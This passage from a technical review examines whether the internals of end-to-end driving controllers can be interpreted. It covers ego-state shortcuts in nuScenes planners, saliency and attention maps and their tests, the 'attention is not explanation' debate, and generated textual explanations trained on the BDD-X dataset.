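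They also report results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. The network with past positions had the better validation score (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove 145 units of distance against 269, with an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs. Still, an engineer with only the open-loop validation scores would have picked the worse driver.

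Causal confusion makes a controller harder to explain even when the feature it relies on has an ordinary name, such as "brake light". An engineer looking for the feature that recognises pedestrians may not find one, and could easily overlook a unit that responds to a small light at the bottom of the picture. In newer controllers, the ego state can play much the same role as the light, and it wouldn't appear in any list of objects in the scene.

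De Haan and colleagues treat every input variable as a possible cause, so $n$ variables give $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can work with any set, then find the right set by letting the network act, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the network's choices differ most depending on the set it uses. This takes fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, an older method. But it assumes that the input consists of separate factors that can be switched off one at a time. A camera image isn't divided that way, and an engineer who already had the right factors would have solved much of the interpretability problem.

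### Planning a path without looking at the road

Gagvani and colleagues cite two 2023 studies on the ego-state shortcut. In one, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues built AD-MLP, the model without perception that Weng and colleagues later retested. It takes 21 numbers as input: the car's position and heading in the last four frames (12), its velocity (3), its acceleration (3), and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right (3). Two hidden layers of 512 units turn these into a path for the next three seconds.

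On the nuScenes recordings, AD-MLP's paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, against 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Weng and colleagues' retest gave different distances but the same order. AD-MLP collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues themselves call it an impractical toy that couldn't function in the real world. The command also contains some information about the driver's future path, because it is "left" if the car in the recording goes on to move more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

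Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past positions came from a human driver, not from the model. They removed those positions and still got an average distance of 0.35 metres. They attributed this to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. Continuing at the current speed gave 0.83 metres, which beat UniAD (1.03) and VAD (1.25) without ego state.

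To find out whether VAD actually used its cameras, Li and colleagues intervened on its inputs:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and drawing the map fell to zero, yet its paths were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. When Li and colleagues changed the speed instead, detection worked as well as before but the paths were far off. An engineer could therefore have seen correct boxes and a correct map on VAD's screen that had very little to do with its path. These averages can hide frames where the camera mattered, though, and the rate at which VAD's paths ran into the kerb rose from 2.5% to 3.7% with blank images.

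Li and colleagues also looked at what their own planner learned from images when its only training signal was the human driver's path. Without the ego state as input, its features were usually most active in the area ahead of the car. With it, they were most active right around the car and frequently behind it. Li and colleagues suspect that the network learned almost nothing useful from the images because it no longer needed them. In that case, an engineer could search those features for cones and pedestrians and find nothing, because the planner was relying mostly on the car's speed.

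Later benchmarks made the shortcut much less effective. *DriveE2E* (2025) tests models in a closed-loop simulation built from real traffic. AD-MLP completed 1% of its drives successfully and did worst of the models tested. It also had the largest error in the open-loop test, probably because the recordings contain more varied driving than nuScenes. Gagvani and colleagues used a Waymo dataset selected for rare scenes such as roadworks and complicated junctions. Newer controllers may still use the ego state, which is useful information for any driver, but ignoring the camera now hurts a model's performance more.

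Gagvani and colleagues measured how much each input contributes to their planner's final internal state, after a sparse autoencoder had rewritten it. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, each with three route intents and two ego histories. Route intent, ego history and the combination of the two accounted for 67% of the variation in that state. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its combinations with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The image clearly matters, but these percentages depend on which two histories the team chose, because two very different histories would make ego history look more important than two similar ones would. The percentages also describe only the internal state, and a small part of its variation could still determine whether the car stops.

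Leaving out the ego state doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. A network that receives several consecutive frames can infer the car's speed from the changes between them, and the speed is then another unlabelled pattern in its activations.

### What changed since ALVINN

ALVINN, Pomerleau's network from 1989, was far easier to inspect. Its camera image had 30 by 32 pixels, and its single hidden layer had 29 units in the first version and as few as four in later ones. Each hidden unit had one weight for each of the 960 pixels, so Pomerleau could draw the weights as a picture, with bright spots where a bright pixel activated the unit and dark spots where it inhibited the unit. Some of these pictures looked like roads. When he trained the network on roads of a single width, the hidden units detected whole roads in particular positions, but when the widths varied, they responded to single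 road edges.

ALVINN's hidden units were connected directly to the pixels, so pictures of their weights made sense. A unit in a later layer of a modern network is connected to other units, so a picture of its weights shows only how much it depends on things that have no names either. Modern networks also have many more units and weights. Kim and Canny's has almost 15 million weights between its 12,800 activations and its first fully connected layer of 1,164 units. Size is the lesser problem, though, because a computer could draw all of those weights.

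The task has also grown. ALVINN followed roads and needed to know little more than where the road was. The road is present in almost every frame, and in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, common and important features tend to get their own units. A controller for city streets needs hundreds of features that are each usually absent, and the toy networks began to overlap features when they were rarely present. Even ALVINN's units were only partly readable, since a person looking at the pictures had to guess which bright spots mattered.

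### Units that people can recognise

Networks often do learn features that people recognise, so some researchers would object that all this is too pessimistic. Elhage and colleagues list several such features from image classifiers, including units for curves, for dog heads facing a certain way and for cars. Similar units appear in networks that different people trained separately, so they are unlikely to all be accidents or wishful thinking. When some researchers doubted the first reports, others responded with very detailed studies of a few units, such as the curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. The road outlines in NVIDIA's steering network are an example of recognisable features in driving.

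Some learned features do have human meanings. The clearest examples are in the early layers of image networks, where edges and curves are useful for almost every picture. Elhage and colleagues found that units with a single clear meaning are much rarer in large language models. The first layers of a driving controller process images much as a classifier does, but many newer controllers plan with transformer blocks like those in a language model. An engineer might therefore find features that clearly detect road edges in the layers near the camera input, but very few recognisable features just before the steering output.

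More recent work focuses less on single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the directions researchers have found respond to one thing much more cleanly than individual neurons do, and that some have been shown to affect what the model does. This gives some reason for optimism about interpretation, since a feature can have a human meaning even if no unit does. But some important directions may not have one. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as properties people understand, because a network might discover a useful property that nobody has thought of yet.

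An engineer can also misread a unit that seems easy to recognise. Suppose the hundred frames that activate a unit most strongly all contain traffic cones. The unit may also respond more weakly to red jackets and tail lights, and these weaker responses could affect the car far more often than the cones do. To find out, the engineer would have to look at ordinary frames too, and then change the unit's value to see whether the car brakes.

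## Does showing where the network looks explain what it does?

Even if nobody can say what the numbers inside a controller represent, an engineer can investigate which parts of the camera image affected them. One tool for this is a saliency map, which gives every pixel a brightness and is laid over the image. If the map for the stopped car were bright on the cone, whether that explained the stop would depend on what the brightness measured.

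### Saliency maps for steering networks

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. A pixel's gradient measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and it can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose the braking command is $2p$, capped at 1, where $p$ is the darkness of the patch from 0 to 1. At $p = 1$ the brakes are fully on and stay on if the patch gets a little lighter, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the patch would release the brakes.

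NVIDIA wanted a map that a car could compute while driving. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced one that doesn't need gradients. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. It then enlarges the deepest average to the size of the previous layer's average, multiplies the two, and repeats this layer by layer back to the image. A pixel is bright in the final map if the activations above it are high in every layer. This took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for an established method whose maps looked very similar. In several test images, the maps highlighted lane markings but not horizontal lines on the road, which are irrelevant to steering.

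VisualBackProp starts at the last convolutional layer, so it leaves out the fully connected layers that turn features into steering. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the bright region may therefore not be what drives the output. For example, suppose the toy controller's $c$ and $p$ were units in the last convolutional layer. With a cone and a patch in view, both units would be equally active, and VisualBackProp could make the cone and the patch equally bright, even though the controller brakes for the patch and not for the cone. Bojarski and colleagues' mathematical justification for their method covers each pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering.

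In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested whether the regions highlighted by their saliency maps affect the steering. They split each image into salient regions and background, then shifted one sideways while keeping the other still. Across 200 images, shifting the salient regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the maps cover most of what the network steers by. But the researchers had first widened every salient region by 30 pixels, so a cone and the asphalt beside it would probably have moved together, and the test couldn't have shown which of them affected the steering.

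Engineers still use such maps to check steering models. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses them to study how a model's focus shifts when it adapts to driving on the left. Some highlighted regions are hard to judge by eye. In *Deep Steering* (2017), VisualBackProp highlighted lane markings and nearby vehicles, but also the silhouette of a valley. The valley might have helped the network anticipate a bend, or it might not have affected the steering at all.

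### How Kim and Canny built attention into a controller

The maps discussed so far come from calculations added to a trained network. Kim and Canny instead built the map into the controller, which uses the map's values to compute the steering.

They began with the block of 10 × 20 × 64 numbers from the convolutional layers, which gives each of 200 locations a list of 64 features. A small additional layer gives location $i$ a score $s_i$. The score depends on the location's 64 features and on the state of an LSTM, a network that carries a list of numbers from one frame to the next as a memory. The softmax function then turns the 200 scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

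$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{200} e^{s_j}}$$

The controller multiplies all 64 features at each location by that location's weight. Earlier attention networks usually summed the weighted features across locations, which would leave only 64 numbers here. Kim and Canny kept all 12,800 because this significantly improved accuracy. A final layer computes the steering value $1/r$ from the weighted features and the LSTM's state. Enlarging the grid of 200 weights eightfold and blurring it produces the attention map.

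Training minimised the absolute steering error over sequences of 20 frames, about one second of driving, plus a penalty meant to make the network attend to different parts of the image over time:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{200}\left(1 - \sum_{t=1}^{20} \alpha_{t,i}\right)$$

As printed, this penalty has no effect, because the attention weights in each frame add up to 1 and the sum is always 200 − 20 = 180. The formula is probably missing a square, since maps trained with a larger $\lambda$ did spread over more of the image.

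Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of video from three sources, and compared their network with one that had no attention and no LSTM, and with one that had only the LSTM. The table gives the average steering error on test data, in degrees:

| Dataset | Driving | No attention, no LSTM | LSTM only | Attention, three values of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 7 hours, highway and city | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44 to 2.56 |
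| HCE (Hyundai) | 1 hour, highway | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.25 |
| Udacity | 8 hours, city | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15 to 4.19 |

Attention made steering slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. Most of these differences are tiny compared with the spread of errors from frame to frame, so the claim that attention doesn't reduce accuracy seems fair. But that claim applies only to steering a moving car, because the network has no brake output and Kim and Canny excluded all frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre per second.

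### Which attended regions affect the steering

The attention maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also regions with no obvious bearing on the steering. Kim and Canny therefore added a causal filter, which works as follows:

1. It scatters 500 points over the attention map at random, with more points where the weights are higher. Because it does this over a series of frames, each point has a position in time as well as in the image.
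2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. Kim and Canny call the groups blobs.
3. For each blob, the filter draws the smallest convex outline around its points and sets every pixel inside to zero.
4. It runs the network on the altered image and measures how much worse the steering prediction gets. Blobs that make no difference disappear from the map.

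The filter removed 62% of the blobs on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE as spurious. A passenger who took every highlighted region as a reason for the steering would have been wrong more often than right on either dataset, even though the controller itself computes and uses the map. Kim and Canny give no figure for Udacity and don't state how small a blob's effect had to be for the filter to remove it.

The filter may also misclassify some blobs, because a change in accuracy isn't the same as a change in output. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees to the left and the network 6. With one blob masked, the network steers 4 degrees. The blob changed the steering by 2 degrees, but the error is 1 degree both times, so a filter based only on accuracy would discard it as spurious. It would also discard a blob that made the steering worse, because masking it reduces the error. An engineer looking for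 a shortcut like the dashboard light would want to keep those blobs. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the mask would avoid the problem.

### Can an unattended region affect the output?

Kim and Canny argue that attention has an advantage over deconvolution maps because it identifies areas that the attention model masked out and that therefore "did not affect network output". If that were right, a dark area on the map would at least let an engineer rule out that part of the image as an influence. For the car on the quiet street, an engineer could rule out the asphalt after seeing that it had almost no weight.

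Softmax weights are never exactly zero. Suppose ten locations score 3 and the other 190 score 0. Each of the ten gets a weight of about 0.051, and each of the others gets about 0.0026. The map shows ten bright cells on a dark background, yet the dark cells together have 49% of the weight.

A cell with a small attention weight can still have a larger effect than a cell with a large one. Kim and Canny kept the locations separate, so the next layer has its own learned weight for each of the 12,800 numbers. If that learned weight is 40 for a feature in a dark cell and 1 for an equally active feature in a bright cell, the dark cell contributes 0.0026 × 40, or about 0.10, and the bright cell contributes 0.05 × 1, or 0.05.

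The attention also comes too late in the network to isolate regions of the image. Each pixel affects the features in roughly 50 cells, so even a weight of zero on the asphalt's cell wouldn't remove the asphalt, because dozens of neighbouring cells would still contain information about it.

Information can also reach the steering output through the LSTM, whose state depends on earlier frames. If the asphalt had a high weight half a second ago, information about it may remain in the state and affect the steering after the attention map stops highlighting it. Kim and Canny also set the LSTM's initial state from an unweighted average of all 200 locations in the first frame, which bypasses the attention weights.

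The causal filter can't find these effects because it tests only blobs. A location with a weight of 0.0026 gets about one of the 500 sampled points, and DBSCAN discards isolated points. So the filter can remove a bright region that doesn't matter, but it can't add dark regions to the map.

### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect map of where the network looks would not show what it responds to there. Suppose the cone and the edge of the dark patch fall within the same cell, and two of the cell's 64 features, $c$ and $p$, respond to the cone and the patch respectively. A weight of 0.05 turns them into $0.05c$ and $0.05p$. Whether the car reacts to the cone or to the patch depends on how the next layer uses these two numbers, and the map would look the same either way. Across the whole map, 200 weights scale 12,800 features without showing what any of them represents. Motzkus and Bernhard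 make this criticism of saliency methods for driving, which they say show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent.

The same limit affects explanations of actions. A bright region over an oncoming lorry is compatible with the network steering away from it, steering towards it, or using it to judge where the centre line is. An engineer usually fills in the sensible reason without noticing. This makes the map seem more plausible, but much of the explanation comes from the engineer's knowledge of driving.

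### Are blacked-out pixels a fair test?

Kim and Canny's filter is an intervention, so its results are much stronger evidence than the raw map. But a blacked-out shape is a strange object on a road, and the filter may have kept some of the blobs (38% and 42%) only because the network reacted to the black shape itself.

Blacking out pixels works particularly badly as a test of the toy controller, because the controller brakes for dark patches. Suppose the road has a cone on it but no dark patch. Setting the cone's pixels to zero leaves a black shape on the road, so $p$ becomes 1 and braking jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. The engineer would conclude that the cone has a large effect, when it has none. Blacking out a real patch only replaces one dark area with another, so the car keeps braking and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the patch has no effect.

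To check whether the black shape itself affects the steering, an engineer could black out a polygon of the same size and shape in an unimportant part of the image and see whether the steering changes as much. Painting over the cone with ordinary road would be better, but someone has to decide what was behind it. NVIDIA's method of shifting pixels avoids black shapes but leaves a visible seam. It also works better for testing steering than stopping, because the cone is still in the image, just slightly to the side. In a simulator, an engineer can delete the cone and render the scene again.

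### Attentional Bottleneck

If attention maps are hard to read because they highlight everything, forcing the network to be selective might help. Kim and Bansal (2020) did this at Waymo in *Attentional Bottleneck*, using a planner called ChauffeurNet. The planner takes drawings of the scene from above rather than camera images. Each drawing covers an area 80 metres on a side, and there are separate drawings for the road map, the route, traffic lights and other road users. The data came from about 60 days of continuous driving.

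Adding ordinary attention to this planner produced vague maps that highlighted almost anything potentially important, and it made the planned paths less accurate. Kim and Bansal then redesigned it so that the weighted features from all 2,500 locations pass through a small layer into a single summary vector, the bottleneck. Because this vector has far less capacity than the full grid, the network has to prioritize the features that matter most for the path. Summing the features would lose their positions, so the design first attaches a position code to the features at each location.

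Some information, such as the layout of the lanes, compresses badly. When Kim and Bansal sent it only through the bottleneck, either the maps became dense again or the planning got worse. So they gave the planner direct access to these dense inputs through a second branch.

They measured how concentrated a map was by its entropy, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is 0 if one location has all the weight and about 7.8 if all 2,500 have equal weight. The bottleneck gave much more concentrated maps than ordinary attention, and the planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's than the original ChauffeurNet's were. Adding the position code made the maps even more concentrated but the paths slightly less close to the human driver's.

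The second branch lets lane layout affect the path without passing through the attention weights, so a dark road on the map isn't evidence that the road didn't matter. The maps are more informative about traffic lights and other vehicles, because information about them has to pass through the bottleneck. But the weights are still softmax weights, and the features under them cover a wide area, so a vehicle that is dark on the map may still have mattered.

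Kim and Bansal also altered some scenes. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned a red light green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. These sensible changes show that the attention responds to the scene. Establishing that the attended object caused the plan would also require removing that object and seeing how the path changed.

In other scenes the map didn't highlight the oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the planner failed to take those lanes into account, or it did and the attention map didn't show it. An engineer would need to retrain the planner in the first case but not in the second, where only the explanation would be wrong, and can't tell from the map which case applies.

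### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers have debated the same question, with better experiments. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text with an LSTM and then assign an attention weight to every word. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, removing heavily weighted words should change it most. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

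They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight, which seems a plausible reason for the prediction, but moving the attention to entirely different words, including "was", gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also made little difference for many other texts.

Attention weights matched a gradient measure of importance much more closely in simpler networks that process each word separately. On the film reviews, the correlation was about 0.65 for these networks, against 0.37 for the LSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every position, so a weight on one position isn't a weight on one word alone. Kim and Canny's controller has the same problem, since each location it weights contains information about a large part of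 the image.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from altered weights. They argued that the parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, one text at a time. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They succeeded, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

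They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the copying network. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. This is a good reason not to call them arbitrary, but it does not show that they caused a particular prediction.

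In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the network. On two sets of news articles it did almost as well as before, and they concluded that attention can't explain a prediction if the network doesn't need it. By this standard, the similar steering errors that Kim and Canny found with and without attention are a reason to doubt that attention explains the steering. Kim and Canny saw them as a good result because adding attention didn't make the steering less accurate. On Udacity, the controller with attention was no better than the LSTM controller without it, so there is little sign that it needed attention. On HCE, attention did reduce the error, from 1.57 degrees to about 1.2.

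Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued in reply that anyone who wants a faithful ranking of inputs should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention still didn't work as an explanation for building trust and reliance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

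In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot as a result, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Plain gradients passed the test. VisualBackProp would fail part of it because it never uses the fully connected layers. Randomising them would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

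### Removing objects from 80,000 driving scenes

Most of this evidence comes from text, and driving researchers could reasonably doubt that it carries over. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested this in *Attention Is Not Relevance* using PlanT 2.0, a recent planner built from transformer blocks. Its inputs are the road layout, speed limit, route, and a list of surrounding objects with their positions, sizes, headings and types. At each of eight layers, attention weights determine how much information from one item goes into another.

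Earlier studies found that attention in the original PlanT was a good guide to important objects. One checked whether a rule-based driver could avoid collisions by watching only the most attended object, and another compared the attention with human judgements of danger. Both tested whether the attention picked out objects that a driver should care about, not whether those objects affected PlanT.

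Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one object at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and ran the planner again. They scored each object's relevance as

$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0},\ \frac{\Delta d}{1.5}\right)$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed in metres per second and $\Delta d$ is the average shift of the planned path in metres. An object counts as relevant if $R$ is above 1. They chose the thresholds because PlanT's plan changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, and 99% of those changes were smaller than 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres.

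Next they ranked the objects by attention and looked for the first sharp drop in the ranking. Everything above the drop counted as relevant according to attention. They combined the weights in three ways, and using only the last layer, a common choice, gave the worst results. Adding up the weights from all layers found the most relevant objects:

| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Picks that were relevant, if attention picked one |
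|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

These figures overstate how well attention performs, because no single setting for the size of the drop achieves all of them. The first two columns and the last use different settings, each chosen for its best result.

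On a simple road, attention nearly always fell on the one object that mattered, usually the car in front. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think this may come from training, since PlanT learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the car ahead. But the car in front often doesn't matter, for instance when it is moving fast enough, and attention still tended to fall on it. In one junction scene, attention fell on a car that was already leaving the junction and not on another that was crossing the planner's path.

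Across scenes with two relevant objects, attention highlighted about half of those objects. In one scene, two slow cars blocked both lanes and the planner braked. Removing either car would have changed the plan, but attention highlighted only the one in the planner's own lane.

The test has weaknesses. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant, so some of the false picks may have been real but modest causes. Removing one object at a time also misses cases where either of two objects would be enough to stop the car. And PlanT doesn't process camera images, so objects can be removed cleanly, but the test doesn't show how a camera-based controller would do. Still, the share of picks that mattered, between 25% and 52%, is similar to the 38% and 42% of blobs that Kim and Canny's filter kept. The two studies were nine years apart and used very different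 controllers and interventions.

Using attention takes less computation than removing objects, because the planner computes the attention weights anyway, whereas removal takes an extra run for each object, perhaps thirty on a busy street. An engineer could use attention to shortlist objects and then test only those, much as Kim and Canny's filter does with blobs. This would work well on a straight single-lane road, but at a junction where two cars affected the plan, the shortlist would typically miss one of them.

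## Can a second network explain the controller in words?

A map of highlighted image regions doesn't help a passenger much, because someone still has to work out why a highlighted region made the car slow down. Kim and colleagues therefore built a system in 2018 in which one network drives and a second writes explanations such as "The car slows down because the light is red". To connect the two networks, they trained the second to attend to the same image regions as the first.

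### A controller with sparser attention maps

The controller closely resembles Kim and Canny's. It takes the latest four frames, each 90 by 160 pixels, and its convolutional layers turn them into 64 features at each of 240 locations. A softmax again gives every location an attention weight. Kim and Canny kept the weighted features of all locations separate, whereas this controller adds them up:

$$y^c = \sum_{i=1}^{240} \alpha^c_i\, x_i$$

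Here $x_i$ is the list of 64 features at location $i$, $\alpha^c_i$ is the controller's weight for that location, and $y^c$ is the context vector, a single list of 64 numbers. An LSTM and some fully connected layers compute an acceleration and a change of course from the context vector, the car's speed and other sensor readings.

Adding up the features removes one weakness of the earlier attention maps. The next layer no longer has a separate weight for each location, so it can't amplify one that is dark on the map. The other weaknesses remain, and the car's speed also reaches the output without passing through the map. The full controller had an average acceleration error of 2.29 metres per second squared, compared with 6.87 for a version that saw only one frame and had no sensor readings. The smaller error is still large, about as much as a car decelerates in ordinary braking.

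Kim and colleagues also wanted maps with fewer bright regions, so they added the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda_c$. Because entropy is lower for more concentrated maps, a higher $\lambda_c$ pushes the controller to concentrate its attention, and they measured what this did to its predictions:

| $\lambda_c$ | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) | Correlation with the driver's acceleration |
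|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 | 0.78 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty more than doubled the acceleration error. The controller with the best-scoring explanations was trained with $\lambda_c = 100$, and its acceleration error was 17% higher than without the penalty. Choosing a controller by its explanation scores would therefore have meant slightly worse driving.

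### Strong alignment, weak alignment and no alignment

Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze its weights and trained the text generator. The generator, another LSTM, produces one word at a time. It receives a context vector and the controller's two outputs for every frame in a clip. Before each word, another set of attention weights determines how much each frame counts. Each generated sentence describes what the car does and explains why. Training raises the probability of the words a human annotator wrote for that clip.

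Freezing the controller means that training the explanation generator can't change how the car drives. But because only the generator is adjusted, training also can't make the controller's computations easier to explain.

In the strongly aligned version, the generator uses the controller's own context vectors, so one attention map serves both networks. In the weakly aligned version, the generator computes its own map $\alpha^j$, and training penalises it for differing from the controller's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another, added up over the frames $t$:

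$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

Suppose an image has just three regions, the cone, the dark patch and the van, and the controller gives them weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A generator that looks mainly at the cone might have 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence for this frame is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.21 + 1.66 + 0 \approx 1.46$$

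The experiments use $\lambda_a = 10$, so this divergence adds 14.6 to the loss. If training moves the generator's weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence drops to about 0.04. It is 0 when the two sets of weights match.

The penalty is larger when the generator misses a region the controller attends to than when it adds one, because each term is multiplied by the controller's attention weight. If the controller divides its attention between cone and patch (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the generator attends almost only to the cone (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), the divergence is 1.24. If the two maps are swapped, the generator attends to a patch the controller nearly ignores, and the divergence is 0.58. A weakly aligned generator can therefore attend to a traffic light that annotators often mention, even when the controller gives the light little weight, and incur only a moderate penalty.

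The third version computes its own map with no penalty, and Kim and colleagues call its output rationalization. This label is too strong, because the generator still applies its map to the controller's convolutional features, which are part of the controller's internal state. The experiment therefore compares generators with a tighter and a looser connection to the controller. A generator with its own image layers that received only the video and the controller's outputs would have been a cleaner example of rationalization.

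### BDD-X: reasons from people who weren't driving

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues created BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset of dashcam videos with written reasons for the driver's actions. It has 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, over 77 hours in all, with 26,228 annotated actions. The annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules. They imagined they were driving instructors, marked when each action began and ended, and wrote separate entries for what the driver did and why.

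None of the annotators had been in the car, and they could pause and rewind the video while looking for actions to justify. So they often knew what the driver did next when they wrote down the reason. The 2026 paper *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* raises the same concern about AI annotators, for whom seeing the future may only make "an already known outcome easier to justify".

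The annotators agreed with one another to a fair extent. In 165 clips, two of them had described the action in identical words, and their explanations scored 200.72 against each other on CIDEr, which measures shared words and phrases and gives more weight to unusual ones. But an explanation from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72. Someone who knew only that the car had stopped could therefore get about two-thirds of the human score by copying an explanation from another stop. The generator has at least that much information, because it receives the controller's acceleration.

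Some reasons are also much more common than others. The word "light" appears 6,116 times in the explanations and "red" 3,979 times, but "pedestrian" only 649 times. "Cone" isn't among the 30 most frequent words.

### Text scores and a fixed sentence

Kim and colleagues scored the generated explanations against the annotators' using CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, and two other measures of word overlap, BLEU and METEOR. These are the CIDEr-D scores:

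| Version | $\lambda_c = 0$ | $\lambda_c = 10$ | $\lambda_c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment ("rationalization") | 61.99 | not reported | not reported |
| Strong alignment | 62.24 | 63.36 | 66.09 |
| Weak alignment | 64.19 | 68.56 | 69.52 |

Every aligned generator beat the unaligned one, the best by 7.5 points. But Kim and colleagues report the unaligned generator only for the controller without the entropy penalty. With that controller, weak alignment gained 2.2 points and strong alignment gained a quarter of a point. The rest of the 7.5-point gain appeared only with a different controller, which had different outputs and image features and might have improved the unaligned generator too.

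In *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion*, Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020) also scored a system that ignores the video and always answers "because the light is red". It got 59.50, only 2.5 points below the unaligned generator and above a standard video-captioning network, which got 53.35. The weakly aligned generator beat the fixed sentence by 10 points, which looks more substantial. Still, if one constant sentence can score this well, the measure can't reveal much about why a particular car stopped.

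A later attempt to rebuild the system shows how much these scores depend on wording. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) reimplemented the strongly aligned version and trained it on the 70% of BDD-X that was available. Its explanations scored 0.33 on BLEU, compared with about 7 in the original work. The smaller training set or different scoring software may explain some of the gap, but the sentences were also poor. A typical one ended with "because the road is", and none of those examined was completely correct. Kühn and colleagues then trained the generator to predict each word's part of speech and penalised badly formed sentences. BLEU rose almost eightfold, to 2.53, although these changes addressed grammar and did not connect the text more closely to the controller.

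They also tried SAX, a London dataset in which drivers commented aloud as they drove. The explanations scored 41.11 there, mainly because the reference sentences were so uniform, with a total vocabulary of 34 words. None of the generated explanations was perfect, and even sentences with mostly correct grammar often gave the wrong reason.

### Five clips out of 250

Kim and colleagues also had people rate the explanations for 250 randomly chosen clips. Three judges scored each explanation from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error). An explanation counted as correct if at least two judges gave it a 1 or a 2.

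| Version | Explanations rated correct | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 64.0% | 160 |
| Strong alignment ($\lambda_c = 100$) | 62.4% | 156 |
| Weak alignment ($\lambda_c = 100$) | 66.0% | 165 |

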